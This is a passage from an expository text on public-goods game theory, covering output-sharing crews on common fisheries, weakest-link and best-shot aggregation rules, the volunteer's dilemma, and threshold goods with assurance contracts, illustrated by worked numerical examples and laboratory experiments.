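The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the shared strategy is a local optimum, but one player could gain by switching to some action a. If every player instead switches to a with a small probability p, the chance that exactly one player switches is roughly proportional to p, and the chance that several do is roughly proportional to p², which is far smaller. The gain from single switches therefore outweighs any harm from several players switching at once, so the shared strategy is not a local optimum.

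The argument requires players to be able to randomise. Consider two partners who each give between 0 and 4 and who both receive

10 − (x₁ + x₂ − 4)² + 2(x₁ − x₂)²

The first square penalises any total other than 4, and the second rewards specialising. If both partners must give the same fixed amount, 2 each is best, and each receives 10. But if one partner gives 3 instead, both receive 11. The best common contribution is therefore not an equilibrium, even though the partners share everything.

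Suppose each partner independently gives 4 instead of 2 with probability 0.1. There is an 18% chance that exactly one does so, in which case each receives 14, and a 1% chance that both do, in which case each receives −6. On average, each partner gains 0.18 × 4 − 0.01 × 16 = 0.56. Once mixed strategies are allowed, giving 2 for certain is therefore no longer a local optimum, and the theorem does not apply to it. Emmons and colleagues proved the theorem for games with finitely many actions. They warn that the proof does not carry over directly to players who draw a continuous action from a distribution such as a bell curve, because these players cannot shift a little probability onto a single action.

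Most contribution games in economics assume that each member gives a fixed amount. In these games, if the group's total payoff is jointly concave in all members' contributions, as it is in the running example, then a symmetric local optimum is the best outcome overall. By Marschak and Radner's observation, it is then also an equilibrium of the pooled game. The two partners' payoff is not jointly concave because it rises when their contributions move apart.

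Emmons and colleagues also show that pooling need not be perfect. If every player's payoff is within some small amount of the common one, nobody can gain more than twice that amount by deviating. But a shared strategy that involves randomising is fragile when several players change at once. If one taxi becomes slightly more likely to choose the work trip, the other does strictly better by driving people home. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, 36% to 60% of the best shared strategies the researchers found were unstable in this way.

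### Crews that share the catch

Members of a group usually free-ride when they pool revenue but pay their own costs. This can be useful on a crowded fishing ground, where boats that work for themselves fish too much. In *Putting Free-Riding to Work*, Heintzelman, Salant and Schott (2008) worked out how to make the two tendencies offset each other exactly.

Suppose N people fish the same ground with a total effort of X. Each unit of effort brings in A(X), which falls as the ground becomes more crowded, and costs c to the person who makes it. The group's net gain is X(A(X) − c), which is largest at the effort X* that satisfies

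A(X*) + X*A′(X*) = c

Now divide the N people into k crews. Each crew splits its revenue equally, but members pay for their own effort. If a crew of s members puts in a total effort of E, one more unit raises its revenue by A(X) + E × A′(X). The person who makes that effort receives a share 1/s of this and pays c, so in equilibrium

A(X) + E × A′(X) = s × c

There is one such equation for each crew. The crews' efforts add up to X and their sizes add up to N, so the sum of the k equations is

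k × A(X) + X × A′(X) = N × c

Total effort therefore depends only on the number of crews and not on how the people are divided among them. Setting X = X* and subtracting the condition for the optimum leaves (k − 1)A(X*) = (N − 1)c, so the right number of crews is

k = 1 + (N − 1)c / A(X*)

For example, let N = 8, A(X) = 13 − X and c = 1. The optimum solves 13 − 2X = 1, so X* = 6 and each unit of effort brings in 7. The formula then gives 1 + 7/7 = 2 crews.

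| Number of crews | Total effort | Revenue per unit of effort | Payoff per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (everyone alone) | 10.67 | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 4.2 | 3.52 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 2.97 |

With two crews of four, each crew puts in an effort of 3. If one member adds a unit, the crew's revenue rises by 7 − 3 = 4. The member receives 1 of this, which just covers the cost, and the three colleagues receive the other 3. The other crew's 3 units of effort each bring in 1 less, so its members lose 3. The colleagues' gain and the rivals' loss cancel out, so the marginal external effect is zero.

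If effort costs nothing, the formula gives a single crew, as it does for the herders. If c is 2 instead of 1, the formula gives 2.87 crews, so the group has to round to three. Total effort is then 5.75 instead of the ideal 5.5, and the group loses only 0.06 of a possible 30.25. The gains are uneven, however, because the eight people form two crews of three and one of two. Each member of the small crew earns 8.53, and everybody else earns 2.19.

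The arrangement can fail because members may leave. In the example with c = 1, a member who leaves a crew of four to fish alone faces two crews whose members still hold back. Once everyone adjusts, the lone fisher earns about 18, four times as much as before. Heintzelman and colleagues found that the arrangement survives if working alone is impossible, forbidden by contract or sufficiently inefficient. For these eight people, effort would have to cost a lone fisher about 3.8 times as much as it costs a crew member. Crews must also differ in size by no more than one member, because otherwise someone would gain by moving to a smaller crew, where members free-ride less.

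When the efficient number of crews is stable, other numbers can be stable too. Heintzelman and colleagues suggest that a mediator could recommend the efficient one, since everyone earns the most with it. They cite two-player experiments in which subjects followed such recommendations 98% of the time, though agreeing with one partner is easier than with seven.

Their model fits some fisheries in Japan, where 147 groups were pooling their income in 1988. Heintzelman and colleagues quote the economists Jean-Philippe Platteau and Erika Seki, who interviewed skippers in the glass-shrimp fishery. The skippers' main reason for pooling was to avoid crowding at the best spots. None mentioned steadier incomes, which had seemed the obvious motive. This supports the model's account of why crews form, though it does not show that the number of crews was efficient.

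The result is efficient only for those who share the resource. If X is the output of competing firms and A(X) is the market price, a cartel can use the same formula to reach the monopoly profit. In the paper's example, twelve firms raise their joint profit from about 18 to 64 by forming four partnerships, and their customers pay higher prices as a result.

### Experiments with crews

Schott, Buckley and colleagues (2004), in *Output Sharing Among Groups Exploiting Common Pool Resources*, tested the idea with twelve people who shared a resource for 15 rounds. Participants kept their own output or split it equally in groups of four or six. Total effort matched the equilibrium predictions and was efficient when the number of groups was optimal. Reshuffling the groups every round did not significantly change total effort, but it spread the payoffs more evenly.

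These participants could not talk to each other, but members of a real crew can. In the example with eight people, suppose each crew agrees on the effort that is best for its own four members. They stop free-riding on one another, and each crew raises its effort from 3 to 4. Total effort rises from 6 to 8, and everybody's payoff falls from 4.5 to 4. The dilemma that sharing removed among the eight individuals returns between the two crews, because each crew still has a reason to make such an agreement. If only one crew does so, its members earn 6.25 each while the others earn 2.5.

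Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2018) observed this in the laboratory in *The Effects of Communication on the Partnership Solution to the Commons*. Without communication, sharing output again led to full efficiency. When members could talk within their sharing groups, they free-rode less and the groups competed harder, so efficiency fell substantially. Efficiency was still higher than when all participants could talk to one another but did not share output. Similarly, the payoff in the eight-person example is 4 when crew members talk to one another, well above the 1.78 that people earn when they fish alone.

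*Shut Up and Fish*, a study of the same setting, found that communication raised total effort and lowered earnings only when the people who talked together also shared output, and that the effect was stronger in fixed groups. Buckley and colleagues likewise found that communication did less harm when partners changed at random, and almost none when the random partners came from different communication groups.

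## How contributions combine: sum, weakest link and best shot

The gap between the best response and the optimum depends partly on the aggregation rule, which turns the members' contributions into an amount of the good. Most of the games so far have used a plain sum. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares the sum with two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets it, as when a community seeks a single prize that any one person's effort might win.

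*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, illustrates all three with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the total work of its builders. If the wall is uneven, its lowest point matters most. If there are several walls, only the highest counts. In Varian's model, effort raises the probability that a system works. Each member bears the cost of their own effort and gains a fixed value if the system works.

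The example with diminishing returns, in which each member's benefit was 10G − ½G² and a unit cost its giver 4, fits this model. Suppose a flood wall is worth 50 to each member if it holds, and a wall of strength G (up to 10) holds with probability 1 − (1 − G/10)². Each member's expected benefit is then 50 times this probability, or 10G − ½G², so the same numbers can be used for all three rules.

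### The sum, and Olson's claim about large groups

Under the sum, as before, the group provides 6 units whatever its size, and the efficient total is 10 − 4/n. With 6 units, the wall holds with probability 84%. Varian proves that the same pattern holds for identical members in general.

| Members | Equilibrium total | Efficient total | Payoff each in equilibrium | Payoff each at the optimum | Group's loss |
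|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 30 | 32 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 36 | 40.5 | 18 |
| 10 | 6 | 9.6 | 39.6 | 46.1 | 65 |
| 100 | 6 | 9.96 | 41.8 | 49.6 | 784 |

The payoffs assume that members split the cost equally.

Whether Olson's claim that large groups fail to serve their common interest holds here depends on how it is read. A large group provides no less than a small one, and its members are better off because they divide the same total contribution among more people. But it falls further short of the efficient total. The equilibrium total is 75% of the efficient total with two members and 60% with a hundred. This share never drops below 60% here, but in the running example, where benefits do not diminish, it falls from 25% with four members to 10% with ten.

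Olson's dilution argument applies if the members divide the benefit 10G − ½G² among themselves. The efficient total is then 6 units for a group of any size. One person alone would provide all 6. Two people would provide only 2 in total, because a unit is worth (10 − G)/2 to each, which falls to the cost of 4 when G = 2. Three people would provide nothing, because even the first unit is worth only 3⅓ to its giver and costs 4.

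If members differ, one of them usually provides for the others. Varian shows that when contributions are summed and unit costs are constant, the member with the highest benefit-cost ratio provides everything and the others free-ride. Olson had earlier called this tendency the exploitation of the great by the small.

### The weakest link

Now suppose each member maintains one stretch of the flood wall, so water comes in where the wall is lowest. A member who gives x pays 4x and gets the benefit of a wall of strength min(x, z), where z is the lowest contribution among the others.

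If x is below z, the member's own stretch is the lowest, and another unit on it is worth 10 − x. That is more than 4 as long as x is below 6. If x is above z, another unit adds nothing and still costs 4. The best response is therefore to match the lowest of the others, but never to go beyond 6:

best response = min(z, 6)

In general, the limit is the level x* at which another unit of the good is worth exactly its cost to one member.

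In equilibrium everybody gives the same amount, because anything above the lowest contribution is wasted. Every common level from 0 to 6 is an equilibrium. If everybody gives 3, for instance, a member who gives less saves 4 per unit but loses about 7, and a member who gives more gains nothing from the extra. At any common level above 6, everybody would want to give less. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove the same result for any preferences that are increasing and convex.

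When everybody gives y, each member earns 6y − ½y², which is 0 at y = 0, 13.5 at y = 3 and 18 at y = 6. The highest equilibrium is also the social optimum for a group of any size. Strengthening the whole wall by one unit is worth n times as much to the group as to one member, but it also costs n times as much as strengthening one stretch, so n cancels. Varian derives the same equality, assuming that members reach the highest equilibrium.

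Contributions still have an external effect. If one member cuts their contribution from 6 to 5, each of the others loses 4.5, but that member also loses 4.5 and saves only 4. Hume's two neighbours draining their meadow were in this position.

Under this rule, the formula V′ = u1 + u2 does not hold when everyone gives the same amount y. A member's benefit falls at the rate 10 − y if only that member gives slightly less, if all the others do, or if everyone does. Adding the first two effects would therefore count the same loss twice.

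At the optimum under the weakest link, the members give 24 units in total, and the wall, which has four stretches, holds with probability 84%. Under the sum, they give 9 units and the wall holds with probability 99%. Varian shows that the optimal reliability is always lower under the weakest link than under the sum.

The cancellation also depends on the members being identical. Suppose two members have unit costs of 2 and 6. The one with the higher cost will not contribute more than 4, so the highest equilibrium is 4, but the group's optimum, which depends on the average cost, is 6. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his original article, finds the same problem for two people with different tastes. Above the level that the more reluctant person prefers, one can gain only at the other's expense. If costs vary at random, a larger group is more likely to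 include somebody with a very high cost, and Varian concludes that under the weakest link, systems become less reliable as they involve more people. Under the sum they become more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with a very low cost.

### Why a smooth rule always leaves a gap

The weakest link can be efficient only because the minimum has a kink. Take any symmetric aggregation rule that is differentiable at the point where everybody gives x, and write g(x) for the amount of the good there. If one member gives a little more, the amount rises at some rate f, and by symmetry f is the same for every member. If all n give a little more, the n effects add up, so g′(x) = n × f. One member's marginal product is therefore 1/n of the group's:

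f = g′(x)/n

An interior optimum with equal contributions requires b′(G) × g′(x) = c, where c is the unit cost. At that point, another unit from one member costs that member c but benefits them by only c/n, so every member wants to give less.

This argument does not apply to the minimum, which has two slopes at a common level: the amount falls at rate 1 if one member gives less and rises at rate 0 if one member gives more. In the flood-wall example, a common level x is an equilibrium under the minimum if s(10 − x) = 4 for some marginal product s between 0 and 1. Setting s = 1 gives the efficient level, 6, and lower values of s give the lower equilibria. Under a smooth rule with the same g(x) = x, s must be 1/n.

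There are smooth rules as close to the minimum as one likes. One family is the power mean, which for two members is

G = [(x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ)/2]^(1/ρ)

When both give x, the result is x. With ρ = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. But for every finite ρ below 1, s is ½ when the members give equal amounts, and the only equilibrium with positive contributions solves (10 − x)/2 = 4. Both members give 2, and the wall holds with probability 36% instead of 84%. In a group of three, nobody gives anything. A very negative ρ rounds the corner of the minimum only slightly, but equal contributions put the members on the rounded part, where a small cut by one member lowers the result half as much as it would at a sharp corner.

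Cornes and Hartley found the same discontinuity in a model where people divide an income w between private consumption and the public good G, and their payoff is (private consumption)^α × G. As smooth rules approach the minimum, the equilibrium contribution in a group of n tends to w/(αn + 1), whereas the best weakest-link equilibrium is w/(α + 1). With α = 1, an income of 12 and five members, these are 12/6 = 2 and 12/2 = 6. Each member earns 10 × 2 = 20 in the limit and 6 × 6 = 36 in the best equilibrium. With 23 members the limit falls to 0.5, while the best equilibrium is still 6.

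In this model the members give 2 each under a plain sum, and they still give 2 each as the rule moves almost all the way to the minimum. Cornes and Hartley therefore warn against using the best weakest-link equilibrium as a guide to situations that only resemble a weakest link. Most real cases probably only resemble one, since making one stretch of a wall slightly stronger than the rest is usually of some use.

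A kink is necessary but not sufficient for the optimum to be an equilibrium. In his correction, Hirshleifer describes rules between the sum and the minimum that rank the contributions and give smaller ones more weight. Suppose there are two members, and the smaller contribution counts fully while the larger one counts half. This rule has a kink at equal contributions, so there is again a range of equilibria, with G from 2 to 6, but the optimum is 7⅓. If the larger contribution has any weight, the optimum is not an equilibrium, because an extra unit from everybody then raises G by more than an extra unit added to the lowest contribution alone.

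Uncertainty has a similar effect to rounding. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg (2011) let each member know only their own unit cost. An extra unit is then useful only if the others turn out to give at least as much. Take two members whose benefit is G − ½G², and let the chance that a member's cost is below c be √c, for c between 0 and 1. A member with a cost of 0.25 would want to give 0.75 if sure the other would match it, but the other has a lower cost, and so gives more, only half the time. In the best equilibrium the member gives 0.5, because the marginal benefit at that level is 0.5 and half of it equals the cost of 0.25. The group provides ⅓ on average, compared with ½ if both knew each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg show that the members can reach the better result if they can tell each other their exact costs beforehand, since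 neither gains by lying.

### The best shot

Under the best-shot rule, only one person in the group should contribute. If four members could each build a flood wall and only the highest would matter, one of them should build to 9 and the rest should give nothing, for a total payoff of 4 × 49.5 − 36 = 162. The best equal contribution is 6 each, which yields a total of only 72 because three of the four walls are useless. Averaging the contributions lowers the group's total payoff here, which cannot happen when that payoff is concave.

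Equal positive contributions are never an equilibrium, since anyone could stop giving without lowering the highest wall. In equilibrium, one member builds to 6 and the other three give nothing. The builder earns 42 − 24 = 18 and the others earn 42 each. There are four such equilibria, one for each possible builder. Cornes and Hartley prove that best-shot games in general have one equilibrium for every player who would be willing to be the sole provider.

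Under the best shot, the amounts are 6 in equilibrium and 9 at the optimum, the same as under the sum. Varian finds that the two rules always give the same amounts when unit costs are constant. Hirshleifer nevertheless concluded that underprovision tends to be worse under the best shot. The amounts don't reflect the fact that people can't share the work under this rule. Four people can contribute 1.5 each under the sum and earn 36 apiece, but under the best shot one person has to provide all 6 units, and everyone would prefer that someone else do it.

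Sometimes the person who would provide the good can do better by transferring income to someone else, who then provides it instead. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, two people have incomes of 8 each, and each person's payoff is private consumption times G. If the first provides the good, she gives 4 and gets a payoff of 16, while the second gets 32. If she first transfers 4 units of income to the second, their incomes become 4 and 12, and the only equilibrium is for the second to give 6. The first then gets 4 × 6 = 24 and the second 6 × 6 = 36, so both gain.

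### The volunteer's dilemma

Identical members may have no way to agree on who acts. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced the simplest version of this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a floodgate is open and any one of n people can close it. Closing it lowers that person's payoff by 4 and raises everyone's by 10, and if nobody closes it, everyone gets 0. An outcome is efficient if exactly one person acts, and every such outcome is an equilibrium. But if nothing distinguishes the members, they can only all act with the same probability.

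Let q be the probability that a given member does nothing. Acting makes a difference only if none of the other n − 1 members acts, which has probability q^(n−1). In equilibrium, members are willing to randomise only if acting is worth exactly what it costs:

10 × q^(n−1) = 4

The best probability for the group to share maximises 10(1 − qⁿ) − 4(1 − q), each member's average payoff. Setting its slope to zero gives

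10n × q^(n−1) = 4

The two conditions differ by a factor of n, as they do for smooth contributions, because a member who closes the gate when nobody else would helps all n people but considers only their own benefit.

| Members | Equilibrium: each acts | Equilibrium: nobody acts | Best shared probability: each acts | Best shared probability: nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 16% | 80% | 4% |
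| 4 | 26% | 29% | 54% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% | 30% | 3% |

The equilibrium chance that nobody acts is 0.4^(n/(n−1)), which rises towards 40% as the group grows. Ten people are therefore less likely than two to get the gate closed, even though the benefit is non-rival. This is the strong form of Olson's claim, and neither the sum nor the weakest link produces it in this example. Each member's expected payoff in equilibrium is 6 for any group size, whereas with the best shared probability of acting it rises from 6.4 with two members to 8.5 with ten. If the members split the cost of closing the gate, the best shared probability would become an equilibrium, by the result of Emmons and colleagues for teams with a common payoff.

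### Taking turns in the laboratory

Many of these difficulties are smaller when members contribute in turn. Suppose two people contribute to the flood wall, one after the other. Under the weakest link, the first knows that the second will match any contribution up to 6, so she gives 6. Varian shows that the highest equilibrium of the simultaneous game is the only equilibrium of the sequential game. Under the sum and the best shot, the first person gives nothing and leaves the second to provide all 6 units.

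Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules. Based on theory, they expected the least free-riding under the weakest link and the most under the best shot. When players moved in sequence, the results strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules. When players chose simultaneously, which they regarded as the harder test, the players made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

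### Large groups and the lowest effort

The best-known experiment on the weakest link is that of John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990). Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, describes the design. In each round, 14 to 16 people chose an effort between 1 and 7 without communicating, and then heard the lowest choice. Each earned, in dollars,

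0.6 + 0.2 × (lowest effort) − 0.1 × (own effort)

Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A person who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. Any of the seven levels is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and 7 is the efficient one.

In the first round, 31% of the subjects chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. But one low choice is enough to pull the group down. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2011), in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, note that in seven sessions the lowest effort was never above 4. After the third round it was 1 in every session. When fixed pairs played the same game, 12 of 14 reached 7.

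Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects the results of several such studies. The table shows the lowest effort in the fifth round.

| Group size | Groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

In theory, the set of equilibria in a weakest-link game is the same for any group size, but members of larger groups need more confidence in each other to raise their effort. Raising effort by one step costs $0.10 and earns $0.20 if everyone else's effort is at least as high, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above one half. In a pair, the other person must be more likely than not to choose the higher effort. With 14 others who choose independently, each must be at least about 95% likely to do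 so.

Uncertainty about the others therefore has the same effect as s in the flood-wall example. Smooth rules that approach the minimum also predict the right direction. With s = 1/n, a step is worth 0.2/n, which is less than the 0.1 it costs in any group of three or more, so effort falls to 1. In pairs the two are equal, so the theory makes no prediction. Crawford notes that efforts showed little or no trend when Van Huyck and his colleagues gave people a new partner in every round. The fixed pairs did much better, perhaps because a person who keeps the same partner can lead by example.

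The cost of effort matters in the same way. According to *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023), Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had two players choose efforts between 110 and 170 and paid each player the lower of the two efforts minus c times their own effort. For any c between 0 and 1, any effort level is an equilibrium if both players choose it. With c = 0.1 the players coordinated on 170, and with c = 0.9 they chose 110 about half the time. Setting s = ½ predicts an effort of 170 when c is below ½ and 110 when it is above.

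These results count against part of Hirshleifer's argument. He suggested that disasters bring out unusual unselfishness because survival may depend on everybody doing their duty, so that the weakest-link rule roughly applies. In the laboratory, the rule alone did not keep a group of 15 strangers above the lowest effort. People in a disaster can usually see and speak to one another, which may matter more than the rule.

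### What raises the lowest effort

Weber showed that a large group can succeed if it starts small. He began with pairs and added people on a schedule that everybody knew until 12 were playing. Several groups whose newcomers had seen the group's earlier results kept their lowest effort above 1, and some kept it at 7. The lowest effort ended at 1 in every group whose newcomers had not seen those results, and in the groups that started with 12 members.

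Communication helps groups coordinate less than one might expect. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit describe an experiment by Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann in which groups of nine announced their intended efforts before each round. Only one of eight groups chose the best level, 7, in every round. In their own experiment, with 210 students, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit handed out a recommendation to choose the best level. It worked in groups that stayed together, but only if somebody also read it aloud, so that everyone knew the others had heard it. It failed in groups whose members changed each round, where only a bonus for good performance worked.

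Letting people choose whom they play with is more effective. In experiments by Riedl and his colleagues, groups of any size reached the efficient level when members had this choice, and earned 40 to 60 percent more than groups without it. High contributors excluded low contributors, who then learned to give more.

Researchers have also studied how close group members feel to one another. An earlier study found that solving a problem together in an online chat gave strangers a group identity that raised their efforts. This result did not replicate, and *Best practices in replication* investigates why. Starmer and Tufano (2022) measured the closeness that groups already had, and found in several experiments, including a pre-registered replication, that close-knit groups were very likely to reach the better equilibria. They attribute this mainly to members' beliefs about each other, and less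 to their concern for each other's payoffs.

In all these games, members receive equal shares of what the lowest effort produces. Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, let members bargain over the shares afterwards. Bargaining could discourage effort by making its return less certain, or encourage it by letting the group punish low contributors with smaller shares. In their experiment, bargaining improved coordination.

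## Thresholds, assurance contracts and best responses that are only locally best

Some goods bring no benefit until total contributions reach a threshold, or provision point. Half a bridge carries no traffic, and a lawsuit that runs out of money before trial is usually lost. The benefit still depends on the sum of contributions, but it arrives in one jump. This jump can make the efficient contribution a best response, much as the kink in the minimum does under the weakest-link rule.

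### A good that costs 100

Suppose a good costs 100 and is worth 35 to each of a group's four members. If their contributions reach 100, the group gets the good. Otherwise, the group gets nothing and the money is lost. Anything above 100 is wasted.

If everybody gives 25, each earns 35 − 25 = 10. A member who gives even slightly less loses 35 and saves at most 25, so 25 each is an equilibrium. With n members, a cost of C and a value of v to each member, an equal share is a best response if v is at least C/n. This is equivalent to n × v being at least C, which means the good is worth its cost to the group. If the good were worth only 24 to each member, nobody would give 25, and the group would be better off without the good because its total value of 96 would be less than its cost of 100.

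The unit that brings the total to 100 is worth 35 to its giver and 140 to the group. The group's value is still n times the giver's, but both are far above the unit's cost of 1, so the difference doesn't affect whether the unit is worth giving. Dubey's theorem does not apply because payoffs jump at the threshold.

Giving nothing is an equilibrium too, since a lone contributor would have to pay 100 for something worth 35 to them. A member's best response is to top up the total to 100 if the others give between 65 and 100, and otherwise to give nothing. The equilibrium the group reaches therefore depends on what members expect. Suppose each of the others gives either 25 or nothing. Giving 25 gains a member 10 if all three others give and loses 25 otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that all three give is above 25/35, or about 71%. If they decide independently and are equally likely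 to give, each must be more than about 89% likely to do so.

Many unequal divisions are also equilibria. If the members give 35, 35, 30 and 0, none of them can gain by changing their own contribution, although one earns 35 and two earn nothing. The same is true of the recycling task in *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026), where two participants have to recycle 84 items between them. Any division that adds up to exactly 84 is an equilibrium, including 28 and 56.

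### When nobody knows the threshold

The jump gives every member a reason to contribute only if they know where it is. Suppose the good will cost between 80 and 120, with every amount equally likely, and members must give before they learn the cost. Each unit contributed between 80 and 120 costs 1 and raises the chance of getting the good by 1/40, which is worth 140/40 = 3.5 to the group. The efficient total is therefore 120, at which each member gives 30 and earns 5. But each unit is worth only 35/40 = 0.875 to the member who gives it, which is less than it costs.

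Within this range, the game is the linear laboratory game with a marginal per-capita return of 0.875. Below a total of 80, a unit returns nothing unless others add more. Giving nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, and when everybody does so, everybody earns 0. If the other three each give 30, a member who gives nothing has a 25% chance of getting the good and earns 8.75 on average, compared with 5 from also giving 30.

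The good can still be provided in equilibrium when the threshold is slightly uncertain. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width w centred on 100, each extra unit given within that range returns an expected 35/w to its giver, which covers its cost as long as w is at most 35. With a range from 85 to 115, for example, it is an equilibrium for everyone to give 28.75, which guarantees the good. Guaranteeing the good is worthwhile for the group until w reaches 80. When w is between 35 and 80, the group should therefore raise the highest amount that might be needed, but its members give nothing in equilibrium.

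In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe an experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg that varied the width w in this way. Groups of ten bought chips to prevent a simulated catastrophe. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each player €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15. Near the threshold, a player has to buy the €1 chips, and one more chip is worth about €(15/w + 0.05) to its buyer.

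| Threshold | Value to its buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150, known | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Groups stopped succeeding where another chip was worth less than its price. Players could announce a group target and their own intended purchases beforehand, but groups with wide threshold ranges still failed. Hurlstone and colleagues note that, across such experiments, people facing an uncertain threshold pledge less than their own proposals for the group would require, and then give less than they pledged.

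Researchers use these games as models of climate negotiations. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the reasoning for large emitters such as China and the United States. If a catastrophe lies beyond a known level of warming, and a country is confident that enough others will cut their emissions, it is in that country's interest to cut its own. If nobody knows the level, the countries again face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

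Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether an early warning could help groups avoid a catastrophe. Their 240 participants played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 per round into a common account. If the account ended below a threshold, the catastrophe occurred and everyone lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed to $84–156 or to $108–132. Leaving the range at $0–240 undermined cooperation. The $108–132 warning increased contributions and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably, and the $84–156 warning did not help.

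The payoffs may explain why even the narrow warning was not enough. If the six members chose their contributions once, knowing that the threshold was between $108 and $132, four giving $20 and two giving $22 would be an equilibrium. Their total of $124 would leave about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. A total of $132 would remove that risk and raise the average payoff from about $14 to $18 each, but a member who gave $22 would then do better to cut back to $20 and accept a small risk.

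### Two steps, and a best response that is only local

Provision of a good with more than one threshold can fail even when everyone knows all the costs. Suppose the four members are raising money for a footpath with lamps. The path costs 60 and is worth 30 to each of them. The lamps cost another 40 and are worth another 20 to each. Building both gives the group a total payoff of 200 − 100 = 100, compared with 120 − 60 = 60 for the path alone, so the group should have both.

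If everybody gives 25, each earns 50 − 25 = 25. A member who gives 24 instead loses the lamps, worth 20, to save 1, and earns 6. Any small cut has a similar result. But once the lamps are lost, further cuts cost nothing until the total falls below 60:

| One member gives (the others give 25) | The group gets | That member earns |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | path and lamps | 25 |
| 24 | path | 6 |
| 15 | path | 15 |
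| 5 | path | 25 |
| 0 | path | 30 |

Giving 25 is only a local best response, because no small change improves on it but giving nothing yields 30. It is therefore not an equilibrium for everyone to give 25.

No other way of dividing the 100 is an equilibrium either. At least one of the four members must give 25 or more, and anyone who gives more than 20 gains by a large enough cut, because cutting a contribution by up to 40 loses only the lamps. The best the members can do in equilibrium is to fund the path alone, for example with 15 each, and each then earns 15 instead of 25. If the path were useless without lamps and the two together were worth 50 to each member, giving 25 each would be an equilibrium, because a member who cut would lose the whole benefit.

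Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) give a similar example in *Provision of Public Goods*, with two people and two streetlights. Each person values the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7, and the lights cost 1 and 1.3. Both lights are worth buying, but if both are bought, one person must pay at least 1.15. That person can cut their payment by 1 and lose only the second light, which they value at 0.7.

### Pledges with refunds

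People can also turn an ordinary good into a threshold good by agreeing to pay only if enough others do. Such an agreement is called an assurance contract, and it is the main way crowdfunding campaigns raise money for public goods. A collector takes pledges, buys the good if they cover its cost, and otherwise returns the money.

Refunds remove the risk of wasting a contribution. If all four members must pledge 25 for the good that costs 100, a member who pledges earns 10 if the others do too and loses nothing if they don't, so pledging is never worse than refusing. Members no longer need the 89% confidence that they needed without refunds.

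Refunds, however, do not remove the equilibria in which the good fails, and they add new ones when members can pledge any amount. Without refunds, the only pure-strategy equilibrium in which the good fails is the one in which everybody gives nothing, because anyone paying towards a project that fails would do better to keep the money. With refunds, all four members pledging 20 is also an equilibrium. The other three pledge 60 in total, so a member would have to pledge 40 to reach the threshold, which is more than the good is worth to them. Pledging less than 20 would not help them either, because their pledge is refunded anyway.

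Bagnoli and Lipman argued that these equilibria are fragile. They looked for pure-strategy equilibria in which nobody uses a dominated pledge, one that some other pledge always matches or beats, and each pledge remains a best response when there is a tiny chance that the others make mistakes. Pledging more than 35 is dominated, because it can only bring a loss or change nothing. Suppose that nobody pledges more than 35 and everybody intends to pledge nothing. One member's pledge can matter if two of the others slip and pledge nearly 35 each. It is unnecessary only if all three slip, which is much less likely, so the member does better by pledging about 30 than by pledging nothing.

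Bagnoli and Lipman proved that the outcomes that pass both tests are exactly the core, the outcomes that no subgroup could improve on by acting alone. For the group of four, these are the divisions in which the pledges add up to 100 and nobody pays more than 35. The result also holds when members have different valuations, but it assumes that everyone knows everyone's valuation.

For a good with several steps, they proposed collecting money one step at a time and stopping for good as soon as a round falls short. In the footpath example, the members would first pledge 15 each for the path and then 10 each for the lamps. Someone who refuses in the last round loses 20 and saves only 10, because they have already given the 15 for the path.

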